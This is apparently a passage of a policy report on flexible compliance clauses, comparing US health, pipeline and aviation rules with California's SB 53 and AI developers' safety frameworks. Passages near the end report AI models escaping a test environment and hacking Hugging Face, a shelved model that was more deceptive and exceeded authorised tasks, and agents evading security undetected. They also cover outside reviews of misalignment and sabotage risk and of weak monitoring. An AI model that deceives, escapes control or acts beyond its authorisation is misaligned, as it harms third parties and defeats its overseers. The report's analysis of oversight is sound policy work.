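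HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal to amend the rule, says some organisations treat "addressable" measures as optional. In 2013, a commenter asked HHS to drop the label because it was ambiguous. HHS refused because it wanted to keep the rule flexible and thought people understood the label.

#### The hospital with an encryption policy

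A court ruling in January 2021 added to HHS's doubts. In 2012 and 2013, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had lost an unencrypted laptop and two unencrypted USB drives that held data on roughly 35,000 people. HHS fined it about $4.3 million. The hospital had told staff to encrypt portable devices and given them the means, but not everyone did so.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the fine. The rule required "a mechanism" to encrypt data, and the judges held that the hospital had one. The rule set no standard for how well the mechanism had to work and did not require it to give "bulletproof protection". According to HHS, the court even thought that an employer could create a mechanism by making staff sign an agreement to encrypt their devices. HHS disagrees with that reading, and its proposal would define "implement" and "deploy" to make clear that a safeguard must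 be operating throughout the organisation.

Drafters of AI laws face the same risk. If a statute requires a developer to have "procedures" for protecting model weights, a court could accept a well-written procedure that half the staff ignore. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, but this reduces the risk only if the framework commits them to safeguards that work, not just to having a policy.

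#### A duty for the regulator to consider

Under an act of Congress signed the same month, on 5 January 2021, when HHS sets a fine, conducts an audit or negotiates a settlement, it must consider whether the organisation had "recognized security practices" in place for the previous 12 months. The organisation chooses which practices to follow. The options include NIST's cybersecurity guidance and a set of health-specific practices that HHS developed with industry, known as the 405(d) programme after the section of the 2015 law that created it.

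Unlike the duty to consider in SB 1047, this one falls on the regulator. HHS may take an organisation's practices into account and still impose a penalty, so the rule isn't a safe harbour. An organisation without such practices is also no worse off than before, so the incentive to adopt them is modest. The incentive also depends on enforcement, because a clinic that never expects a fine has little reason to care about a smaller one.

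#### The proposal of January 2025

HHS has proposed ending the distinction between required and addressable measures. Organisations would have to carry out all of them except in what Covington's *HHS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Update the HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) calls "limited circumstances", though they could still choose how to meet many of the standards. HHS's advisory committee had suggested a milder change that would let an organisation adopt a documented, reasonable alternative but remove its option to do nothing.

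HHS gives two main reasons. First, attacks have grown. Between 2018 and 2023 the number of reported breaches doubled, and the number of people affected rose by 950%, to over 160 million. Second, organisations weren't complying, even though the rule was flexible and there was plenty of official guidance. In a 2021 survey of health security staff, only half said their organisation encrypted data in transit everywhere.

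Audits of 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017 found that only 14% of the hospitals, insurers and other organisations directly covered by HIPAA, and 17% of their contractors, were substantially meeting their duty to analyse risks. Of the directly covered organisations, 94% had failed to manage their risks adequately.

But risk analysis and risk management were required measures, and organisations mostly failed at them anyway. This weakens the case that the word "addressable" was the problem, and it suggests that making encryption compulsory would achieve little at organisations that expect no inspection. The survey on encryption supports HHS better, though it doesn't distinguish organisations that had a good reason not to encrypt from those that hadn't bothered. The rise in breaches doesn't show that the old rule caused them, since criminals also discovered how profitable it is to hold a hospital's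 data to ransom.

HHS estimated the first-year cost at about $9.3 billion, according to the National Law Review. HHS also says most existing obligations wouldn't change substantially, because encryption, for example, is now so cheap that nearly everyone should already be using it. Both statements can be true if many organisations are far from meeting their existing obligations.

One objection to the proposal, that organisations would have to guess what compliance means, applies directly to flexible compliance clauses. The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations", without naming any source. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health record software, raises the objection in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) and wants HHS to name the 405(d)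 programme. The association concedes that the programme has published nothing new since 2024 and last updated its core documents in 2023. If HHS named it, the legal standard for passwords could go without updates until the programme resumed its work. If HHS names no source, two hospitals could follow different respectable sources and find out only during an investigation which one HHS accepts.

HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026. It has since moved it to its list of long-term actions, with a target of July 2027, according to the EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026). HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms that the old rule, with its addressable measures, stays in effect in the meantime. The new rule therefore has no results to measure.

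### Pipelines: prescriptive for a year

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down the line that carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Criminals had broken into its office computers through an old remote-access account protected only by a password, and locked its data. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The line stayed shut for about five days, and drivers emptied petrol stations across the south-east.

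Until then, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, had relied on voluntary guidelines. Within three weeks it ordered major operators to report cyber incidents and compare their practices with the guidelines. In July it issued a second directive listing specific protective measures and deadlines. Because this was an emergency order, TSA didn't have to invite public comment first.

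Operators soon complained that parts of the list suited office computers better than the equipment that opens valves and runs pumps. A pipeline company may have to wait for planned maintenance to install a security update, whereas an office can restart its computers overnight. An update that hasn't been tested on the pipeline's control system could also stop the flow of fuel. Operators could ask TSA to approve alternatives, but officials had to handle these requests one at a time.

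TSA rewrote the directive in July 2022. The new version sets four results to reach:

- separate the office network from the control system, so that the pipeline can keep running safely if hackers get into the office;
- keep unauthorised people out of critical systems;
- monitor those systems continuously for attacks;
- deal with known software flaws in good time, according to risk.

Each operator writes a plan for reaching these results, which TSA must approve. If an operator can't install an update without disrupting the pipeline, it has to say what it will do instead about the flaw the update was meant to fix. Once TSA approves the plan, inspectors can hold the operator to it. The operator must also have a programme for testing whether its measures work.

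TSA thus gave operators more freedom over methods without letting them judge their own choices, as AI developers can under SB 53.

The episode is fair evidence against writing a detailed technical rule in ten weeks with no public comment. It is weaker evidence against detailed rules that engineers have had time to check. It also shows that a regulator can start with fixed requirements and loosen them, although doing so gave operators a difficult year. Schuett and colleagues recommend the reverse order for AI. TSA renewed the looser directive in later years, and in November 2024 it proposed a similar permanent regulation that would also cover railways.

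### Small aircraft: a list of accepted methods

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every new aircraft type before a manufacturer can sell it. By the 2010s, its regulations for small aeroplanes, called Part 23, had accumulated decades of detailed requirements, many written for metal airframes and piston engines. A manufacturer with a new idea, such as an electric motor, often had to negotiate special conditions with the FAA. Approval cost so much that manufacturers kept selling old designs, and owners went without safety equipment that would have been cheap in other products.

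The Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013 required the FAA to rewrite Part 23, its rules for small aeroplanes, and the new version took effect in August 2017. The rules on spins, in which a stalled aeroplane drops while rotating, illustrate the change. The old version generally required an ordinary single-engine aeroplane to recover from a one-turn or three-second spin within one further turn. But many fatal stalls happen too close to the ground for any recovery, so an aeroplane could pass the test without being much safer in those stalls. The new version instead requires that an ordinary single-engine aeroplane not tend to depart inadvertently from controlled flight. A designer might achieve this with the shape of the wing or with electronics that stop the pilot from stalling.

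A goal that broad could have left manufacturers and officials arguing about every design, so the FAA requires manufacturers to use a means of compliance that it has accepted, which may be an industry consensus standard. ASTM International, a private standards body, set up a committee to write these standards, and its members include manufacturers and regulators from several countries. The committee can revise a standard much faster than the FAA can amend a regulation. The FAA then decides whether to accept the standard, and when it accepted the first batch in 2018, it accepted some only with its own changes. A manufacturer can also propose its own method or, in most areas, keep using the old detailed requirements.

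Of the arrangements in these four cases, this one comes closest to a flexible compliance clause without the main weakness. Industry experts write the methods and each firm chooses among them, but a method counts only after a public authority has examined it. Under such a system, the oil industry's lobby group could not have lowered the legal standard just by publishing a weaker document.

The arrangement needs a standards body with usable standards and a regulator whose engineers can tell good standards from poor ones. The FAA had that expertise after decades of certifying aircraft. An AI agency could probably list acceptable methods for model security fairly soon, but it might have to accept tests for dangerous capabilities provisionally and withdraw them as models changed. ASTM also sells its standards, so the public may have to pay to read the ones used to judge whether an aeroplane is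 safe enough.

Accident figures can't yet show whether the new Part 23 is safer. It applies to new designs, which take years to develop and certify, and most small aeroplanes now flying come from designs that the FAA approved under older rules.

### Who reviews the firm's own choice

| Rewrite | What prompted it | Who has to accept a firm's own method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Rule, 2021 | Data breaches, above all at Equifax | For the named measures, the firm's own Qualified Individual | In force, with a reporting duty since 2024 |
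| Health Security Rule, proposed 2025 | More breaches, poor audit results, the MD Anderson ruling | Nobody in advance, but few exceptions | Unfinished; target of July 2027 |
| Pipeline directive, 2022 | Operators' trouble with the 2021 directive | TSA approves each plan | Renewed; permanent version proposed in 2024 |
| Part 23, 2017 | Cost and delay in approving new designs | FAA accepts each method | In force |

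The two agencies that gave firms more freedom review a firm's methods in advance, while the two that moved towards fixed measures regulate far too many organisations to do that. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and politics played a part in all of them, but the FTC said it required encryption because it could not review so many firms' methods in advance.

Whether regulators added or removed requirements also depended on who complained. They added requirements because of breaches that hurt the public and removed some because of costs to firms. Neither kind of complaint shows whether a rule does more good than harm.

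Even good figures on what happened after a rule change could mislead, because officials tend to act after an unusually bad year. Suppose an industry averages six serious breaches a year, and the regulator tightens its rule after a year with ten. The next year will probably have fewer than ten even if the new rule does nothing. To find out whether the rule helped, researchers would need several years of counts from before the change.

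Illinois's AI act takes effect a year before developers have to publish frameworks or hire auditors, so the state may incidentally collect a year of incident reports to compare with later ones. The comparison won't cleanly show the effect of those duties, because the same companies already have to publish frameworks in California.

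## What AI developers can choose from and what they have chosen

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so the largest AI developers have worked under a flexible compliance clause for most of a year. They could choose from US government guidance, international standards, a European code and papers from their own industry group. Most of these documents explain how to organise work on risk and leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

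### What is on the menu

California legislators deliberately left the choice of standards open in SB-53. According to an analysis for the State Assembly, the July 2025 version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". After Governor Newsom signed the bill, the law firm WilmerHale predicted in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* that developers would look first to NIST's generative AI profile and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

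NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A company puts someone in charge, works out how people will use its system, tests the system and acts on the results. NIST wrote that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". A developer could therefore follow all of it and still release a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, if the developer had decided that this risk was tolerable.

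NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024 adds more than 200 suggested actions. It lists access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as one of 12 risks, but sets no minimum standard for handling any of them. NIST addressed frontier AI more directly in a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which it revised in January 2025. The draft advises developers to predict a model's dangerous capabilities before training it and to set their own limit in advance on how much misuse risk they would accept.

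Unlike NIST's guidance, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard that an accredited auditor can certify a company against. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its systems against them and chooses controls. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company can leave one out if it justifies the omission. Two companies could both hold the certificate even if one refuses to release any model that could help a novice grow a pathogen and the other accepts that risk, as long as each follows its own documented process.

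Anthropic holds one of these certificates, which it describes on its voluntary commitments page as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". The certificate is good evidence that the company has adopted the standard and runs a management system, but poor evidence about whether any particular model is safe, because the auditor doesn't judge that.

A flexible compliance clause that leads developers to these documents can therefore leave them to decide what level of risk is acceptable, because the legislature relies on the standard and the standards body does not set that level.

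Security documents are more specific. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, written for government contractors that hold sensitive information, contains about 100 requirements, such as multi-factor authentication and limits on who can access the information. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. Their specificity fits the earlier prediction that officials could write detailed rules for security sooner than for dangerous capabilities.

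Europe's standards bodies are still working on standards for high-risk systems, so developers of general-purpose models have the code of practice instead. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The code specifies much more of the procedure than NIST or ISO does, but each signatory must still define its own tiers of risk. It must be able to measure these tiers, which are usually defined by what a model can do. Before release, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

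Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its papers on thresholds, capability tests and safeguards are probably the closest thing to a written record of "industry best practice", though they mostly describe approaches developers could take rather than commit members to a common limit.

| Document | Who can check that a developer follows it? | Does it fix a threshold for catastrophic risk? |
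|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | Nobody certifies it | No |
| NIST draft on misuse risk | Nobody certifies it | No; the developer sets one in advance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Accredited auditor | No; the developer sets its own criteria |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | European Commission | No common one; the developer must define measurable tiers |
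| Frontier Model Forum papers | Nobody | No |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Outside assessors | No, but it lists specific security requirements |

### What experts agreed on in 2023, and what companies have agreed since

There is no common threshold even though experts largely agree on general practices. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading developers should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits of their models, restrict unsafe uses and have people attack their models to find weaknesses. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements.

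The researchers chose whom to invite, and experts who liked the idea of best practices may have been more likely to respond. The statements were also short and general, so an expert could agree that developers should test for dangerous capabilities without a view on which test to use, how long to run it, or what result should stop a release.

In May 2024 companies went further in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set its own thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that twenty leading companies signed.

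CSIS compared nine US state bills, international codes and industry proposals as they stood in June 2026. All nine included the same four measures: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the model's risks and reducing them. They did not agree on outside evaluation, in which someone other than the developer checks its work, although nearly every expert in the 2023 survey had supported it. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. New York's legislators also dropped theirs.

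### Who signed the European code

The European Commission's August 2025 list showed about two dozen signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the EU's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list.

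Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the act, so it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing doesn't prove good conduct, because the companies signed a year before the Commission could fine them, and a company that expected the code to become the usual way of complying had little to lose by signing early.

### One document for the law and another for ambitions

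On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control and the company's response to safety incidents. Anthropic argued in the announcement that legal standards should be "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can adapt as best practices emerge.

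Anthropic has this Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has set out the company's own safety commitments since 2023. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, calls the framework a weaker alternative with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments", meaning the use of models inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes this criticism and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

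OpenAI has done something similar. The news site TensorFeed describes the company's Frontier Governance Framework as the legally enforceable part of its safety rules, while its older Preparedness Framework goes further than the law requires.

A company can have an innocent reason for keeping two documents, because lawyers want a text that answers the statute point by point and safety researchers want one they can revise as they learn more. But SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework", so a company that puts its most demanding promises in the other document can abandon them with less legal risk. It still can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models, wherever it publishes them.

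The five largest US developers had safety policies before the law took effect. The table shows how each developer defined danger in 2025 and which outsiders have since had access. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Developer | How its 2025 policy defined a dangerous model | EU code | Outside testing or assessment by mid-2026 |
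|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds, each requiring stronger safeguards | Signed | CAISI agreement; METR pilot |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Signed | CAISI agreement; METR pilot |
| Google | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and loss of control | Signed | CAISI agreement; METR pilot |
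| Meta | Whether the model would significantly help with, or uniquely enable, a catastrophic attack | Refused | METR pilot |
| xAI | Maximum rates of dangerous or dishonest answers | Safety chapter only | CAISI agreement |

CSIS reports that the government tests models before release under the CAISI agreements. METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents working inside the four participating companies escaping the companies' control. Both arrangements are voluntary.

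Most of the thresholds describe a capability in words, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. Developers use their own judgement to decide whether a model has crossed one. Only xAI's policy set numerical limits that an outsider could check with simple arithmetic.

### How xAI's limits disappeared

In its first framework for SB 53, dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and lied less than half the time on MASK. This test compares a model's answer to a question asked neutrally with its answer under pressure to lie.

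These limits were lenient. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would have passed. And if a model had a 4% chance of answering each time someone rephrased a dangerous question, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. But the limits were clear enough that if xAI had released a model that answered 6% of the restricted questions, the Attorney General could have shown that the company had broken its own framework.

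On 30 June 2026 xAI replaced the document.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards it "references" | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001, Frontier Model Forum practices | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Limit on dangerous biology and chemistry answers | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No number; the risk must be "acceptable" |
| Limit on dishonesty | Less than 1 in 2 on MASK | No number |
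| Tests | Names several public benchmarks | Refers to benchmarks without naming them |
| Security | Enough to stop a motivated thief who isn't backed by a state | Based on NIST SP 800-171; also considers state-backed attackers |

In the new version, xAI (2026) will release a model only if it determines that the remaining risks are acceptable. It mentions "risk tiers" for each category of risk but doesn't publish them, and it doesn't explain in the sections on risk why it removed the two limits. It says generally that it may change its approach as it gains experience.

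SB 53's incentive to keep promises vague could explain the change. Another plausible explanation is that xAI kept numerical limits but stopped showing them to the public. Much of the June text follows the EU code closely, including a list of test methods that runs from question sets to "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. The code requires a signatory to define measurable tiers, but the signatory can give the details to the Commission and publish only a summary. The result under SB 53 is the same either way, because the law's penalty applies to what the published framework commits the company to.

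The June version is better in some respects. It commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year and adds harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. It also drops the earlier claim that xAI's models were less capable than a human professional at cyberattacks, and describes such attacks as a core risk. The security commitments became more specific, while the limits on model behaviour became less specific. Similarly, the security documents that developers can choose from are more specific than the risk documents.

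Neither version shows that the standards changed what xAI does. In both, xAI writes that it evaluates NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 every year and integrates them into its benchmarks and safeguards. But neither of those standards contains a benchmark, and a company that already tested its models could cite both without changing its tests. The reference to SP 800-171 means more, because an assessor can check whether a company meets that document's requirements. xAI says it "adopted" its security standards "based on" SP 800-171, which does not commit it to meeting every requirement.

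Because wording is easy to copy, similar wording may also spread without any change in practice. METR (2025) publishes a free template framework with example language and blank sections. An earlier edition followed a draft of the EU code.

### Anthropic's reasons for giving up a promise

Anthropic made the most disputed change of 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Calvin points out that version 3, from February 2026, abandoned that commitment. Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk instead, arguing that the world might end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

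The argument is a version of the circularity problem, though there is a respectable reason for it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar provision since April 2025, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

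Anthropic's reasoning could be correct. A pause by one company might achieve little, and honestly saying it won't pause alone is more useful than making a promise it would break. But the change shows that a self-chosen rule does little to constrain a company once it becomes burdensome to keep, because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

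### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Two organisations have graded the five developers. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores their written policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published ratings in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a US advocacy group that wants much tighter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade each company in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Its grades below are from December 2025.

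| Developer | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 18% | D |

The graders agree on the top two companies and on xAI's weakness, but they disagree about Google and Meta, probably because SaferAI grades what a company has written about managing risk, while the institute's panel also considers conduct such as sharing information and dealing with present-day harms. All these grades date from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they can't show whether companies improved once they had to comply.

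The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. A company gets few points for a good test if it hasn't also estimated how likely a disaster is, which nuclear operators do routinely and AI developers can't yet do well. SaferAI's more detailed study, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), addresses this by comparing companies with one another as well as with the ideal. It scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and none got more than 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52%.

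That result suggests that even the leading developers could improve a lot by adopting practices that some competitor already follows. But a flexible compliance clause that required them to do this, as California's March 2024 draft nearly did, would still have produced a framework that earned about half the available points.

People who grade documents can also reward the wrong thing. A grader who counts the topics a framework covers would probably prefer xAI's June version, while one who looks for a limit the company could be caught breaking would prefer the December version.

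### A complaint that OpenAI broke its own rules

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. The release became the best-known test of whether a developer's own framework binds it. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, a safety report OpenAI published with the model, treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity, which OpenAI had not done for any earlier launch. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

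The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then broken California law. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires the extra safeguards only if a model has high cybersecurity capability and can also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI didn't think this model could work on its own for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report.

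OpenAI therefore wrote the rule, decided how dangerous the model was, and explained what the rule meant when it released the model. None of this shows bad faith. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence for rating the model "High", so it could have avoided the safeguards by withholding that rating. But if developers can settle ambiguities in their own favour when they release a model, a duty to follow a framework constrains them less than it appears to.

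A court might not have accepted OpenAI's reading. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and they could treat a framework the same way. But they are also reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, which would help the developer. No ruling or penalty has been reported, so nobody knows which principle a court would follow. Outsiders can still use a published framework to look for breaches. The Midas Project found the alleged breach by comparing two public documents, which it could not have done if OpenAI had promised only to apply "appropriate safeguards".

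In a more serious incident that summer, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't apply. A likely reason is that the act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the act, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

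### When a developer holds back its own model

The following month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

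This is the clearest sign so far that a developer's own standards can stop a release. OpenAI had a commercial reason to launch, and no regulator was reported to have ordered it not to. But OpenAI might have made the same decision without a written standard, out of commercial judgement or fear of new laws. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can't tell how close the model was to the limit, or how many earlier models OpenAI released with similar results.

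In November, OpenAI described a more formal process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now prepares safety cases, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI reviews its own safety cases, whereas a British offshore operator needs a regulator to accept its safety case. The new process may well catch dangers that the old one missed, but it depends on reviewers being able to refuse a launch that their employer wants.

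### What one outside reviewer found at Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its reasoning more closely than most companies have, so readers can compare its published account with what those outsiders saw. The most detailed evidence of weaknesses therefore comes from a company that agreed to be examined.

Early in the year, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the first version and a revised version three weeks later. METR published a description of the differences between them.

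In August Anthropic published a longer report covering its models from February to July. According to a security specialist's reading in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen requests and answers for help with known chemical and biological weapons. A framework that promises filters has the same weakness as the encryption policy in the Texas hospital case, which didn't ensure that staff encrypted devices. Anthropic deserves credit for finding and reporting the gap, but nobody reading its framework during those 11 months could have known about it.

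In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

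The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report. These led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that reads only published frameworks could likewise form too favourable a view of any developer.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

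Anthropic then widened METR's access. The journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving a six-person METR team company computers, office space and nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk staff. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of the team's risk analysis, although it could still redact non-public information.

Two reports followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This was hard to judge partly because, according to ai.rud.is, the models scored near the top of the company's best task-based tests, which could no longer distinguish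 one model from the next. When that happens, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on judgement, and an informed outsider can reach a different conclusion from the developer's.

METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk in its companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since evidence of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research could also reveal methods that rivals might copy. The redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is still an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

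*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims. At Anthropic, a non-profit has done much of the verifying, with the company's permission. The act only requires developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, so a company that expected an unfavourable review could decline to have one.

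## What reviews of California's first year concluded

Most reviewers of SB 53 agree that someone other than the developer should check its safety work, but they disagree about whether the state should also decide what that work has to achieve. All of them had little evidence to work with. The law had been in force for less than a year, and the most alarming evidence came from incidents that the law may not have required anyone to report.

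### Companies design, government checks

In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026), Ziosi and 12 co-authors defend the basic approach of SB 53. They argue that legislators who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. In their view, SB 53 addresses this dilemma by making developers disclose evidence that can inform later laws. In the meantime, companies design their own safety practices, since they hold much of the expertise.

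The Carnegie review defends SB 53 but says the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It calls on California to build up outside evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research.

They also list the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. SB 53 doesn't let any California agency set that level, but New York's new office might set it by rule.

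More detail might not mean more commitment. If officials press a developer for detail, it could write five pages on how it thinks about a test without promising to run it, to avoid breaking a promise.

Scott Singer, the lead writer of the Carnegie report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a contributor, were reviewing an idea they had helped develop, since both had worked on the 2025 California report that first outlined the approach. Several contributors changed jobs after finishing their work on the Carnegie report. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. The report discloses these moves, which aren't evidence that anyone softened a finding. But they show that few people know this subject well, and that the same people often design the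 rules, review them and then work for an organisation that has to apply or obey them.

### The least a company could do

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had argued the opposite in late 2025, before the law took effect, relying mainly on the text of the statute. It argued that nothing in SB 53 stops a big developer from writing, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI also says the act doesn't require a company to reduce the risk if it finds that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk.

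The first of these warnings hasn't come true, since none of the five largest developers has published anything that blatant. The second came true after six months, when xAI replaced its numerical limits with a promise that the remaining risk would be "acceptable".

The Carnegie view is more persuasive if the concern is how developers usually behave, and ARI's is more persuasive if it is what the law would let the worst of them do. What the law permits matters more for catastrophic risk than for an ordinary product, because a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

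ARI was arguing against copying SB 53 into federal law, and part of its argument is weaker for California. Congress can take years to update a statute, so ARI wants a federal agency to have the power to change which models and incidents the law covers. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could amend SB 53 directly.

### The incidents of 2026 and the state's report

On 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom asked for ways to strengthen the law. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. He also cited AI agents that had got past their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He gave the Government Operations Agency two months to advise on four ideas:

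- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs;
- having developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified;
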